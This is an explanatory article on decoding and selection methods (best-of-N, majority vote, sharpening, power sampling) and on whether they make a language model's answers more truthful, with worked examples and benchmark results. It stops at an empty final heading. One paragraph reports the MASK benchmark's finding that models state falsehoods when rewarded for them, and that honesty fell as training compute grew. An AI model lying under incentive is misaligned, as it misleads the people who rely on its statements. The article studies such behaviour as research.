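# Can reweighting a language model's own samples make it more truthful than its typical answer?

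## What reweighting means and how truthfulness is measured

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text and produces an answer by sampling from those probabilities. If a user asks it the same question many times, it gives different answers, some true and some false. Reweighting means changing how often each possible answer is returned, without adding answers the model could not have produced. For example, a user might sample twenty answers and keep the most common one, or the one that a second program rates highest. The question is whether such a procedure gives truer answers than the model typically does.

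Reweighting a language model's own samples can make it more truthful than its typical answer, but only if the property the procedure favours goes together with truth among the model's answers to that question. Favouring common answers helps when those answers are true, but if the model has picked up a popular misconception, it will return that misconception more often. Favouring confident, well-written answers may or may not make the results truer.

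### A distribution over answers

Models build text out of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole answer $y = (y_1, \dots, y_n)$ to a question $x$ is the product of these:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}).$$

A sample is one answer drawn token by token in this way. Temperature is a setting $\tau$ that controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. The sampler raises each next-token probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results to sum to one. At $\tau = 1$ the draw follows the model's own probabilities, and below 1 it favours likely tokens more strongly. As $\tau$ approaches zero, the sampler takes the most probable token at every step, which produces the greedy answer.

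The greedy answer need not be the most probable answer. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, give an example with two-token answers, where "ab" has weight 0.40 and "ba" and "bb" have 0.25 each. Answers starting with "b" have a total weight of 0.50, so the greedy procedure picks "b" first and ends on an answer of weight 0.25, missing "ab". Finding the most probable whole answer is hard in general. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, show that it is NP-hard in the worst case, so researchers don't expect to find an efficient method that works for every model. Computing the probability of a given answer is easy, though, so people draw samples and choose among them.

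Many different texts can state the same answer, so for short factual questions it is simplest to let $y$ be the final answer and $p(y)$ the total probability of all the texts that arrive at it. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a test of common misconceptions, includes the question "How long is a goldfish's memory?" OpenAI's GPT-3 answered three seconds, but goldfish remember things for months. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model answers "months" with probability 0.3, "three seconds" with probability 0.5 and "a day" with probability 0.2.

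### Reweighting

Write $w(y) \ge 0$ for the weight that a procedure puts on answer $y$. The new distribution is

$$q(y) = \frac{p(y)\,w(y)}{\sum_{y'} p(y')\,w(y')},$$

or $q(y) \propto p(y)w(y)$ for short. Only the ratios between weights matter, and an answer with $p(y) = 0$ stays at zero whatever its weight. Any procedure that draws samples and hands one of them back fits this form, since one can recover its weights afterwards as $w(y) = q(y)/p(y)$.

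Best-of-N draws $N$ samples and returns the one with the highest score from a scorer, which is any rule that assigns each answer a number. Let $F(y)$ be the probability that one random sample scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the probability that it scores strictly lower. If no two distinct answers tie, best-of-N returns $y$ exactly when all $N$ samples score no higher than $y$ and at least one of them is $y$. The probability of this is $q(y) = F(y)^N - F^-(y)^N$, the formula in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026). When every answer has a tiny probability, the weight on $y$, which is $q(y)$ divided by the probability of drawing $y$ in one sample, is close to $N F(y)^{N-1}$. This weight depends only on the answer's rank, and it rises more steeply near the top as $N$ grows.

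Majority vote, also called self-consistency, draws several samples and returns the most frequent final answer. It uses no explicit scorer, but it still reweights answers. Each answer's weight is its chance of winning the vote divided by its chance of appearing in one draw.

Sharpening shifts weight towards answers to which the model already gives high probability. The simplest version sets $w(y) = p(y)^{\alpha - 1}$ with $\alpha > 1$, so that $q(y) \propto p(y)^\alpha$. Huang and colleagues use a more general weight, $\exp(s(y)/\beta)$, where $s$ is a score computed from the model alone and $\beta$ controls how gentle the selection is. When $s = \log p$, the weight becomes $p(y)^{1/\beta}$, which is sharpening with $\alpha = 1 + 1/\beta$. Lowering the temperature gives a different distribution because it acts on one token at a time. In the two-token example, squaring the probabilities of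 whole answers favours a first token "a" (0.16 against 0.125), while a temperature of one half favours "b" (0.25 against 0.16).

### The covariance identity

Let $t(y)$ be 1 if answer $y$ is true and 0 if it is false. Under the original distribution, the expected truth $E_p[t]$ is just the chance that one random sample is true. Under the reweighted distribution it is

$$E_q[t] = \sum_y q(y)\,t(y) = \frac{E_p[w\,t]}{E_p[w]}.$$

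Subtract $E_p[t]$ from both sides and put everything over the same denominator:

$$E_q[t] - E_p[t] = \frac{E_p[w\,t] - E_p[w]\,E_p[t]}{E_p[w]} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_p(w, t)}{E_p[w]}.$$

The denominator is positive, so selection raises the chance of a true answer exactly when the covariance is positive, that is, when weight and truth are positively correlated among the model's own answers to that question.

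This result is the selection term of the Price equation in evolutionary biology. *Multiscale selection in spatially structured populations* states that selection shifts the average of a trait in a population by the covariance between the trait and relative fitness, which is fitness divided by its mean. The full equation has a second term for traits that change between parent and offspring. That term is zero here because reweighting an answer does not change whether it is true.

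Since $t$ takes only two values, the identity also has a form that is easier to use by hand:

$$\frac{q(\text{true})}{q(\text{false})} = \frac{p(\text{true})}{p(\text{false})} \times \frac{\text{mean weight of the true answers}}{\text{mean weight of the false answers}}.$$

For the goldfish question, suppose a scorer gives "months" a weight of 0.8, "three seconds" 0.4 and "a day" 0.2. The products $p(y)w(y)$ are 0.24, 0.20 and 0.04, which sum to 0.48, so reweighting raises the probability of "months", the true answer, from 30% to $0.24/0.48 = 50\%$. The identity gives the same gain of 0.20, since the covariance is $0.24 - 0.48 \times 0.3 = 0.096$ and $0.096/0.48 = 0.20$. To produce a gain, the scorer only has to weight the true answer above the average false one.

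Squaring the probabilities instead lowers the true answer's share. The squares are 0.09, 0.25 and 0.04, so the share falls from 30% to $0.09/0.38$, about 24%. Squaring weights each answer by the model's own probability, which on this question is highest for the misconception. The table applies several rules to the same three answers.

| Rule | Weight on "months" (true) | Weight on "three seconds" | Weight on "a day" | Chance of a true answer |
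|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random sample | 1 | 1 | 1 | 30% |
| Weights from the scorer | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 50% |
| Best of 2, same scorer | 1.7 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 51% |
| Squared probabilities | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 24% |
| Majority vote of 3, ties broken at random | 0.92 | 1.12 | 0.82 | 28% |
| Always the most probable answer | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0% |

The identity holds for any weights, so finding out whether a particular scorer tracks truth takes an experiment. But the identity does rule out improvement in some cases. For example, if every answer the model might give to a question is false, $t$ never varies, the covariance is zero, and no weighting helps.

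A scorer can have a good record across many questions without helping to choose between answers to any one of them. If it gives every answer to an easy question the same high score and every answer to a hard question the same low score, its scores will correlate with truth over a whole test. But selection gains nothing, because the weights are constant within each question and cancel. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) raise a related worry about classifiers that label single statements as true or false. Such a classifier may succeed by detecting uncertainty, and knowing that one answer is wrong is not the same as knowing the right one. They therefore measured how often a correct answer outranks an incorrect answer to the same question.

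The covariance that counts is with the weight, which can behave differently from the score. Change the goldfish scorer so that "a day" gets 0.9 instead of 0.2. Score and truth still correlate positively, and using the scores directly as weights raises truth from 30% to 39%. Best-of-2 also gives 39%. Best-of-8 gives 16%, because with more samples the top-ranked answer nearly always turns up, and the top-ranked answer is false. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, work out the gentle end of this. For exponential weights built on a score $r$, the gain in true quality $J$ is approximately

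$$A\sqrt{d} + Bd, \qquad A = \sqrt{2}\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(J, r)}{\sigma_r},$$

where $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of the score and $d$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new distribution has moved from the old. The plain covariance between quality and score decides the first steps. The second term, $Bd$, is a correction for curvature, and a negative $B$ means that the gain has begun to level off. The formula makes no prediction for hard selection.

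The derivation doesn't depend on $t$ measuring truth, so the same equation gives the change in other traits, such as length, confidence or politeness. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the equation to training, in a simulation small enough to compute exactly. The simulation kept the rewards fixed and varied how a second trait was distributed across the answers. This changed how the trait developed during training without affecting the course of the reward, so a rising score is weak evidence about how other traits are changing.

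### What counts as truthful

Four words do different jobs in this field, and writers often swap them.

Accuracy is the share of questions that a model answers correctly. *Truthful AI* (2021) defines a truthful system as one that mostly succeeds in not stating falsehoods. Abstention, or declining to answer instead of guessing, is therefore truthful, though it doesn't count as a correct answer. Informativeness is how much an answer reduces the uncertainty that the question raised. Honesty depends on whether what a system says matches what it believes, so a system can be honest but mistaken.

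Accuracy and truthfulness are two choices of $t$ in the identity. An abstention counts as 0 for accuracy and 1 for truthfulness, so the same weights can raise one while lowering the other. If "I don't know" replaces "a day" in the goldfish example, still at probability 0.2, truthfulness is 50% and accuracy is 30% before reweighting. If a cautious scorer then weights "I don't know" four times as heavily as each of the other two answers, truthfulness rises to 69% and accuracy falls to 19%.

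*TruthfulQA* measures truthfulness in this sense. It has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. Lin and colleagues wrote the questions to draw out false answers that a model gives because they are common in the human text it learned from, which they call imitative falsehoods. They selected 437 of the questions by testing candidates on GPT-3 and discarding those it consistently got right. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "No comment" always counts. Human judges score informativeness separately.

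Scoring informativeness separately proved important. With its standard prompt, the largest GPT-3 gave true answers to 20% of the questions, and answers both true and informative to 18%. Another prompt told it to avoid common myths and to reply "I have no comment" unless certain. This raised the share of true answers to 58%, the best of any model in the original study, but the share of true and informative answers rose to only 21%. Most of the apparent gain in truthfulness came from uninformative answers. UnifiedQA, a question-answering model with 60 million parameters against GPT-3's 175 billion, also reached 58% true, but only 8% true and informative. The human participant scored 94% and 87%.

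Larger models did worse on the test in 2021, as one would expect if they had learned the misconceptions better. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) note in *The MASK Benchmark* that still larger models have since reversed the trend. In *No One Size Fits All*, Cho, Watson and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, scored 81.4% on the multiple-choice version. That format is easier to score, and the result is not comparable with the 58% for written answers.

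SimpleQA, from *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), is a set of 4,326 short questions, each with a single indisputable answer. It includes only questions that OpenAI models got wrong in at least one of four attempts. Most are about obscure facts, such as who received a certain engineering award in 2010, so a typical failure comes from ignorance rather than a misconception. A grading model labels each response correct, incorrect or not attempted, so accuracy and truthfulness can be computed from the same run. The last column below is 100% minus the percentage of incorrect answers.

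| Model (2024) | Correct | Not attempted | Incorrect | No false answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1% | 75.3% | 19.6% | 80.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 35.0% | 36.1% | 63.9% |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 1.0% | 60.8% | 39.2% |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 42.7% | 9.2% | 48.1% | 51.9% |

The least accurate of the four models is the most truthful. Which model is best depends on how harmful a wrong answer is, and Wei and colleagues suggest building that into the score by giving one point for a correct answer, none for an abstention and minus $k$ for a wrong one, with $k$ chosen to suit the application. At $k = 9$, a model scores above zero only if it is right on more than 90% of the questions it attempts, and none of the models they tested reached that level.

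Neither test measures honesty. To measure it, Ren and colleagues put a model in a situation that rewarded a false statement about some fact. They then asked it about the same fact several times in neutral terms, took a consistent reply as its belief, and counted the earlier statement as a lie if it contradicted that belief. Across 27 models, the correctness of beliefs rose with training compute (a rank correlation of 0.87) while honesty fell (−0.60). So a selection method that makes answers more accurate does not necessarily make the model more honest.

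### Random sample or greedy answer

Whether a method is "more truthful than the typical answer" depends on which answer counts as typical. This is usually either one random sample at temperature 1 or the greedy answer, and their accuracy can differ widely. On obscure factual questions, Gekhman and colleagues found an average accuracy of 13.3% for a random sample and 21.2% for the greedy answer across three open-weight models. A selection method that scored 18% on those questions would be much more accurate than a random sample but less accurate than the greedy answer.

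The most probable answer can be more or less accurate than a random sample. If the true answer has probability 0.4 and six false ones have 0.1 each, a random sample is right 40% of the time and the most probable answer is always right. On the goldfish question, a random sample is right 30% of the time and the most probable answer is always wrong. The covariance identity uses the random sample as its baseline, so a claim that reweighting beats the greedy answer needs a separate comparison.

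### Where a gain can come from

Reweighting can make answers more truthful by removing sampling noise. In the case just given, the true answer has probability 0.4 and the rest is scattered over other answers, so the true answer is the most likely one, but a single sample often misses it. Majority vote over enough samples, or strong sharpening, would fix that. Greedy decoding would very often give the same answer from a single generation, so a gain over a random sample may be worth little in practice.

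Another source is latent knowledge, which is information in the model that identifies the true answer even though its typical answer is false. The goldfish scorer with weights 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2 would be an example if its weights came from the same model that typically answers "three seconds". Huang and colleagues accept that a model can't create information it lacks by improving on itself without new data, but they argue that the obstacle is computational, because the model can be better at judging an answer than at producing it. One way to get this judgement is to ask the model whether a proposed answer is correct and use the probability it gives to the word "True". Another is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts correctness from the model's hidden states, which are the numbers it computes on the way to an output.

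The remaining source is information from outside the model. Running the proposed code against tests provides it, and so does a person checking an encyclopaedia. A reward model trained on people's ratings of other answers also provides some, but that information is partly about what people like.

A probe depends partly on outside information, because it learns from examples that someone has labelled correct or incorrect. Gekhman and colleagues excluded the facts under test from the training examples, so that the probe could learn how correctness shows up in the hidden states but not the answers themselves. They also compared the probe with a rule that picks the sampled answer with the highest probability. Without that control, a probe that had only learned to find the model's most probable answer could beat the greedy answer, and the improvement could be mistaken for evidence of latent knowledge.

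## Favouring the answers the model finds most probable

The scorer that needs the least extra computation is the probability the model gives to an answer. The model already computes this probability while generating, so selecting on it needs no second model or labelled examples. This selection makes answers truer only if more probable answers are more often true, which researchers usually study through calibration.

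### What calibration implies

Take all the questions on which a model's three candidate answers have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The model is calibrated on them if the first answer is the true one on half of these questions, the second on 30% and the third on 20%. A random sample picks each answer exactly as often as that answer is true, and the draw does not depend on which one is true. Its chance of being right is therefore

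$$\sum_y p(y)\cdot p(y) = 0.5^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.38.$$

A rule that always returns the most probable answer is right with probability $\max_y p(y) = 0.5$. The ordering holds for any calibrated distribution, because

$$\sum_y p(y)^2 \le \max_y p(y) \sum_y p(y) = \max_y p(y),$$

with equality only when all the answers the model might give are equally probable. Sharpening falls in between. If $q \propto p^\alpha$, the chance of a true answer is $\sum p^{\alpha+1} / \sum p^\alpha$, which is 42% at $\alpha = 2$ and 47% at $\alpha = 4$.

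This gain comes from removing sampling noise and needs no latent knowledge.

Calibration also limits how often a rule that uses only the three probabilities can return a true answer. It does so with probability $\sum q(y)p(y)$, a weighted average of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which can't exceed 0.5. A scorer would need latent knowledge or outside information to do better on these questions.

All of this is true only on average. On half of these questions the most probable answer is false, so the rule removes any chance a random sample had of being right. The goldfish question, where "three seconds" had probability 0.5, would be one such question.

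### Calibration before and after preference training

A base model has only learned to predict the next token of existing text. Developers usually then tune it to follow instructions and to produce answers that people prefer. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 is the standard reference for how this tuning affects calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites it for the finding that base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, where a single token such as "B" is the whole answer, but that instruction tuning and preference training hurt calibration even when accuracy improves.

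A free-form answer can be worded in many ways, so its probability is the total across all its wordings. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled many responses to each question at temperature 1 and used a strong language model to reduce each response to a short answer. They took the share of responses that gave the most common answer as the model's confidence. Across four datasets and models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Instruction-tuned models were not reliably calibrated in any format, and neither were base models that reasoned step by step before answering.

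Their explanation starts from the training objective. Suppose a base model were 70% confident in its answers to some set of questions but right on only 60% of them. Moving some probability away from its most common answer would lower its training loss, so training should make such an easy improvement. But the model can only make this adjustment if it can predict, before it starts writing, which answer it is likely to reach. This is plausible when the question is the capital of France, but much less so when the problem takes a page of working. Preference training optimises something other than the probability of existing text, so the argument gives no reason to expect calibration afterwards.

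The measurement covers only the most common answer. This is enough to determine how often the most probable answer is right, but using the sum of squares also requires the smaller probabilities to be calibrated.

It is less clear how much of the damage comes from the training and how much from the chat format. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) points out that earlier work had tested instruction-tuned models only in chat format. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, such models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when a user supplies it. In *Mapping from Meaning* (2025), the phrasing of a question affected the answers of Llama 2's chat version more than those of its base version.

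Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers seems to raise confidence further. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that it worsened overconfidence on contest mathematics, where every model tested already had an expected calibration error above 0.3. Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. The damage may be reversible. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), supervised fine-tuning of Qwen3-4B-Instruct gave an error of 0.034, compared with 0.135 for reinforcement learning on the same data. However, some confidence scores come from asking the model directly, so these figures may not reflect how often each answer appears in samples.

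Overconfidence alone changes how much accuracy is gained by selecting the most probable answer, but not which answer that is. Suppose training raised the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to the fourth power and rescaled them to sum to 1, giving about 0.87, 0.11 and 0.02, while the answers stayed true as often as before. A random sample would then be right 47% of the time instead of 38%, and the most probable answer would still be right 50% of the time, so the gain from selection would shrink from twelve points to three.

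In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) tested lower temperatures on MATH500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems. Lowering the temperature to 0.25 raised the accuracy of the base model Qwen2.5-7B from 39.0% to 63.1%, but raised that of the instruction-tuned version only from 73.1% to 75.4%.

### Across questions and within one question

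The probability of a text depends on its wording and any working it shows, so it can vary differently from the probability of the final answer. In *When are likely answers right?*, Zenn and Geiping (2026) tested how well text probability tracks correctness on six benchmarks, with eight ways of generating text and models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Olmo3 families.

Across questions, a response's probability predicted its correctness fairly well. With Qwen3-8B-Base, more probable responses were much more often correct on MATH500. The relation was weaker but still positive on GPQA (graduate-level science), HumanEval (short programming tasks), MedQA (medical exam questions) and MMLU (academic knowledge). It was negative on IFEval, a test of instruction following. The correlation tended to be stronger where the model was more accurate.

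Probability was a much weaker guide to correctness among answers to the same question, which is the comparison that selection requires. For each question, Zenn and Geiping drew 32 responses at temperature 0.25 and correlated the responses' probability with their correctness. The correlations were spread evenly around zero, and only MATH500 had a positive average. Weighting votes by probability often did worse than counting every vote equally. Settings that produced more probable text did not reliably produce more correct text, and no method consistently beat plain low-temperature sampling across the benchmarks.

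Samples drawn at such a low temperature all come from the high-probability end of the distribution, so the correlation over the full range could be stronger. A weak correlation within questions is also compatible with base models being well calibrated on short answers, because much of the variation in text probability within one question may come from phrasing and length. For example, "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are the same answer but have very different text probabilities.

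### Sharpening as a self-reward

Huang and colleagues treat selection by probability as one case of selection by self-reward. A self-reward is any score computed from the model alone. They call a model sharpened if, on all but a fraction $\epsilon$ of prompts, it gives at least $1-\delta$ of its probability to the responses with the highest self-reward. When the self-reward is $\log p(y)$, these are the most probable responses.

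If the most probable response $y^\star$ has probability above one half, greedy decoding already finds it. At every step, the next token of $y^\star$ has a conditional probability at least as large as $p(y^\star)$, so no other token can be more probable. When $p(y^\star)$ is below one half, greedy decoding can miss $y^\star$, and finding it by sampling takes on the order of $1/p(y^\star)$ draws. Huang and colleagues prove that for some classes of models, any method that only draws samples and evaluates their probabilities needs a number of draws that grows with the average of $1/p(y^\star)$.

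They also tested the idea directly by drawing 50 responses to each prompt and keeping the most probable. This often improved on greedy decoding across six tasks and seven models. On a mathematics test, correct responses from Phi-3.5-mini had noticeably higher probabilities than incorrect ones, although that comparison pools responses to different questions.

One can also train a model towards its own probable responses. The usual objective rewards a new distribution $q$ for producing them and penalises it for moving away from $p$:

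$$E_q[\log p(y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p).$$

The maximiser is the sharpened distribution $q \propto p^\alpha$ with $\alpha = 1 + 1/\beta$, also known as the power distribution, so a clever sampler and a training run with self-reward can aim at the same target. Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, use this link to train a model on power samples, which moves the cost from each query to a single training run. They also show that any gain in true quality depends on its covariance with the self-reward. Zenn and Geiping give a formula for the rate of change, which for truth $t$ reads

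$$\frac{d}{d\alpha} E_{p_\alpha}[t] = \mathrm{Cov}_{p_\alpha}(t, \log p).$$

The covariance is computed under the sharpened distribution $p_\alpha$, so its sign can change as $\alpha$ grows. Suppose the true answer has probability 0.35, one false answer has 0.40, and 25 other false answers have 0.01 each. Squaring the probabilities and renormalising ($\alpha = 2$) raises the true answer's share from 35% to 43%, because it nearly eliminates the 25 less likely false answers. At $\alpha = 4$ the share is back down to 37%, and it tends to zero as $\alpha$ grows. Mild sharpening can therefore help even when the most probable answer is false. On the goldfish question, sharpening hurts from the start, because "months" has a lower log-probability than the model's average answer.

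### Why a low temperature is not enough

Lowering the temperature to $1/\alpha$ raises each next-token probability to the power $\alpha$ without looking ahead. To follow the power distribution, the sampler would have to raise the probability of every complete continuation to the power $\alpha$ first and add up afterwards. Write $v$ for a candidate next token and $z$ for everything that might follow it. Given the text so far, the relative weights on $v$ are

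$$\text{power: } \sum_{z} p(v, z)^\alpha \qquad\qquad \text{temperature: } \Big(\sum_{z} p(v, z)\Big)^\alpha.$$

When choosing the first token, the power distribution raises the probability of each possible sequence to a power and then adds the results, whereas temperature sampling adds the probabilities first. In the earlier two-token example, "ab" has probability 0.44, and "ba" and "bb" have 0.28 each. At $\alpha = 2$, the power distribution gives "a" a weight of $0.44^2 = 0.194$ and "b" a weight of $0.28^2 + 0.28^2 = 0.157$, so it starts with "a" 55% of the time. A temperature of one half gives "a" the same weight but "b" a weight of $(0.28 + 0.28)^2 = 0.314$, so it starts with "a" only 38% of the time.

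Tomihari and Sato show that the odds of one token against another differ between the two methods by a factor of exactly $\exp\big((1-\alpha)(H_a - H_b)\big)$. Here $H$ is the Rényi entropy of order $\alpha$, which measures how widely probability is spread over the continuations after a token. In the example, $H_a = 0$ because "b" always follows "a", and $H_b = \log 2$. The factor is 2, which matches the ratio of the odds, 1.23 to 0.62. Power sampling thus favours tokens that lead to a few very probable continuations. Karan and Du argue that this suits reasoning, where one plausible-looking early step can commit the model to a poor line of argument.

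### The Metropolis–Hastings sampler

Sampling exactly from $p^\alpha$ would require adding up $p^\alpha$ over every possible text. Karan and Du avoid this with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method that only needs the ratio between the probabilities of two candidates. They build the response in blocks of 192 tokens, with $\alpha = 4$:

1. Extend the current text by one block, sampling from a proposal model. For the reasoning tests, the proposal was the same base model at temperature 0.25.
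2. Pick a position $m$ in the text so far, uniformly at random. Keep everything before it and let the proposal model write the rest again. Call the old text $x$ and the new one $x'$.
3. Accept $x'$ with the probability $A$ given below. Otherwise keep $x$.
4. After ten rounds of steps 2 and 3, go on to the next block, and stop when the response is complete.

The acceptance probability is

$$A = \min\left\{1,\; \frac{p(x')^\alpha}{p(x)^\alpha} \cdot \frac{p_{\text{prop}}(x_{\ge m} \mid x_{<m})}{p_{\text{prop}}(x'_{\ge m} \mid x_{<m})}\right\}.$$

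The first ratio favours the more probable text. The second corrects for the proposal model writing some texts more often than others, which would otherwise count in their favour twice. In the two-token example, suppose the current text is "ba" and the unmodified model, used as the proposal, suggests "ab". The product is $(0.44/0.28)^2 \times (0.28/0.44) = 1.57$, so the sampler always accepts. For the reverse move, the product is 0.64, so it accepts 64% of the time.

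With enough rounds the output follows $p^\alpha$, and how many it takes depends partly on where each rewrite starts. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points*, note that a proof may commit to induction in its first few lines, and that a uniformly chosen position rarely falls that early, so most proposals rewrite details of the same approach. Zhou et al. instead choose positions where the model's uncertainty about the next token has just jumped, and report higher accuracy than with uniformly chosen positions.

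### Results on reasoning tests

Karan and Du compared power sampling with ordinary sampling, low-temperature sampling and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that they applied to mathematics problems. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Test | Ordinary sample | Temperature 0.25 | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
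| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GPQA | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GPQA | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | GPQA | 27.3 | 29.3 | 36.4 | 35.9 |

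Power sampling beat ordinary sampling in all nine comparisons, by up to 52 points. But in eight of them, sampling at low temperature alone produced more than half of the gain, with almost no extra compute. Power sampling's largest lead over GRPO, with Phi-3.5-mini on HumanEval, arose partly because GRPO training made the model worse.

The size of the gain also depends on how one runs the baseline. In *Power-SMC*, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary sampling from Qwen2.5-7B scored 64.0% on HumanEval, almost twice Karan and Du's figure. Power sampling reached 76.2%, a gain of 12 points, compared with 29 in Karan and Du's test. They also found that the Metropolis–Hastings sampler took 10 to 43 times as long as standard decoding. Their faster alternative extends many candidate texts in parallel, regularly discarding low-weight texts and copying high-weight ones.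 It took at most 3.3 times as long as standard decoding, with similar or better accuracy in most settings.

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (October 2026) tested power sampling on harder problems from AIME, an invitational American mathematics contest. They kept Karan and Du's main settings, allowed up to 8,192 tokens, and included the greedy answer as a baseline. They drew the ordinary samples at a temperature of 0.6.

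| Model | Test | Greedy | Ordinary sample | Power sampling | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | MATH500 | 71.8 | 71.1 | 73.5 | 84.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | AIME 2024 | 16.7 | 10.0 | 9.6 | 23.1 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | AIME 2025 | 13.3 | 9.6 | 13.8 | 22.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 16.7 | 26.7 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | AIME 2025 | 23.3 | 20.8 | 20.4 | 26.3 |

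On AIME, power sampling shows no consistent advantage over greedy decoding and stays well below the model trained with reinforcement learning. Small differences from greedy decoding should be read with caution, because each AIME year has 30 problems and the greedy column comes from one run, so three points is a single problem. With power sampling, the share of AIME responses with no final answer rose from 12.2% under ordinary sampling to 22.4%, and the share ending in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%.

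The MATH500 result helps explain the smaller gain. Over eight runs with Qwen3-4B-Base, power sampling solved 400 of the 500 problems at least once, and ordinary sampling solved 408. Power sampling solved only two problems that ordinary sampling never did. Its average was higher because it solved the same problems more reliably, as would be expected if it removed sampling noise.

However, Zhou and colleagues report that their version, which chooses positions better, outperformed the baselines on the 2026 AIME as well as on MATH500, HumanEval and GPQA. The baselines included best-of-N with a similar token budget. Part of the October result may therefore be due to the sampler not exploring enough.

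### The most probable text may be a bad target

Talwar and colleagues doubt that these samplers reach the power distribution. When they ran the parallel method with 64 candidates and $\alpha = 4$, the weight concentrated on about eight candidates within 64 tokens, and the final candidates had only six distinct beginnings among them. The Metropolis–Hastings sampler behaved increasingly like a search that accepts only more probable text. They also tested a cruder procedure that ran 16 low-temperature samples and, after every 64 tokens, kept the four most probable and copied them. It scored 70.0% on MATH500 with the base Qwen2.5-7B, against 70.6% for the parallel power sampler.

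They then trained models to match $p^\alpha$ directly, which removes the sampling problem. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B scored 78.4% on MATH500, up from 75.4% with low-temperature sampling, and 41.0% on GPQA, up from 35.1%. Phi-3.5-mini gained less on MATH500 than it had with the approximate sampler. The base Qwen2.5-7B collapsed into very short responses, because every extra token multiplies the probability of a text by a number below one. If each token has probability 0.95, a 20-token response is about 10,000 times as probable as a 200-token one, and the fourth power raises that ratio to about $10^{16}$. The approximate samplers avoided this collapse because they never got close to sampling from $p^\alpha$.

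This reweighting can also make the true answer less likely when its probability is split among several texts. Suppose three lines of reasoning, each with probability 0.2, reach the true answer, one with probability 0.3 reaches a false answer, and unlikely texts make up the rest. The true answer has probability 0.6. Raising each text's probability to the fourth power reduces the true answer's share to about 37%, because the false text is more probable than any one of the three that reach the true answer.

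Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, found similar losses with majority voting, another way to reach the most probable answer. Voting over eight power samples instead of eight ordinary ones lowered accuracy in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 18.5 points. In the setting they examine most closely, the total probability of correct texts rose, but the probability of the leading false answer rose more. They also show that a fixed $\alpha$ sharpens the distribution far more for some questions than for others. For $\alpha$ near 1, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original distribution is about $\tfrac{1}{2}(\alpha-1)^2$ times the variance of $\log p$, which differs from question to question. Their remedy, which reversed the losses, weights texts by rank within a question, with the weights levelling off near the top.

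### From reasoning to facts

The basic gain from calibration also applies to factual questions. Base models are calibrated on short answers, so their most probable answer should beat a random sample on average. In Gekhman and colleagues' test of obscure facts, the greedy answer also beat a random sample, but those models were instruction-tuned and may not be calibrated.

There is less reason to expect power sampling to add much to that. Its advantage over low-temperature sampling comes from taking into account how a long text might continue. If the answer is a single token, nothing follows it, so the sum of powers equals the power of the sum and the two methods are identical. For a short name or date, the difference is usually small, and greedy decoding finds the most probable text whenever that text has a probability above one half.

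Zenn and Geiping found a positive average relation between probability and correctness among answers to the same question on MATH500, but not on the more knowledge-heavy MMLU, MedQA or GPQA. When they took majority votes over power samples, accuracy mostly improved on MATH500 and fell on GPQA and MMLU. The knowledge-heavy tests mix recall with reasoning, so they are imperfect stand-ins for plain factual questions. But these results give no reason to assume that a gain in mathematics will carry over to factual accuracy.

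### Popular misconceptions
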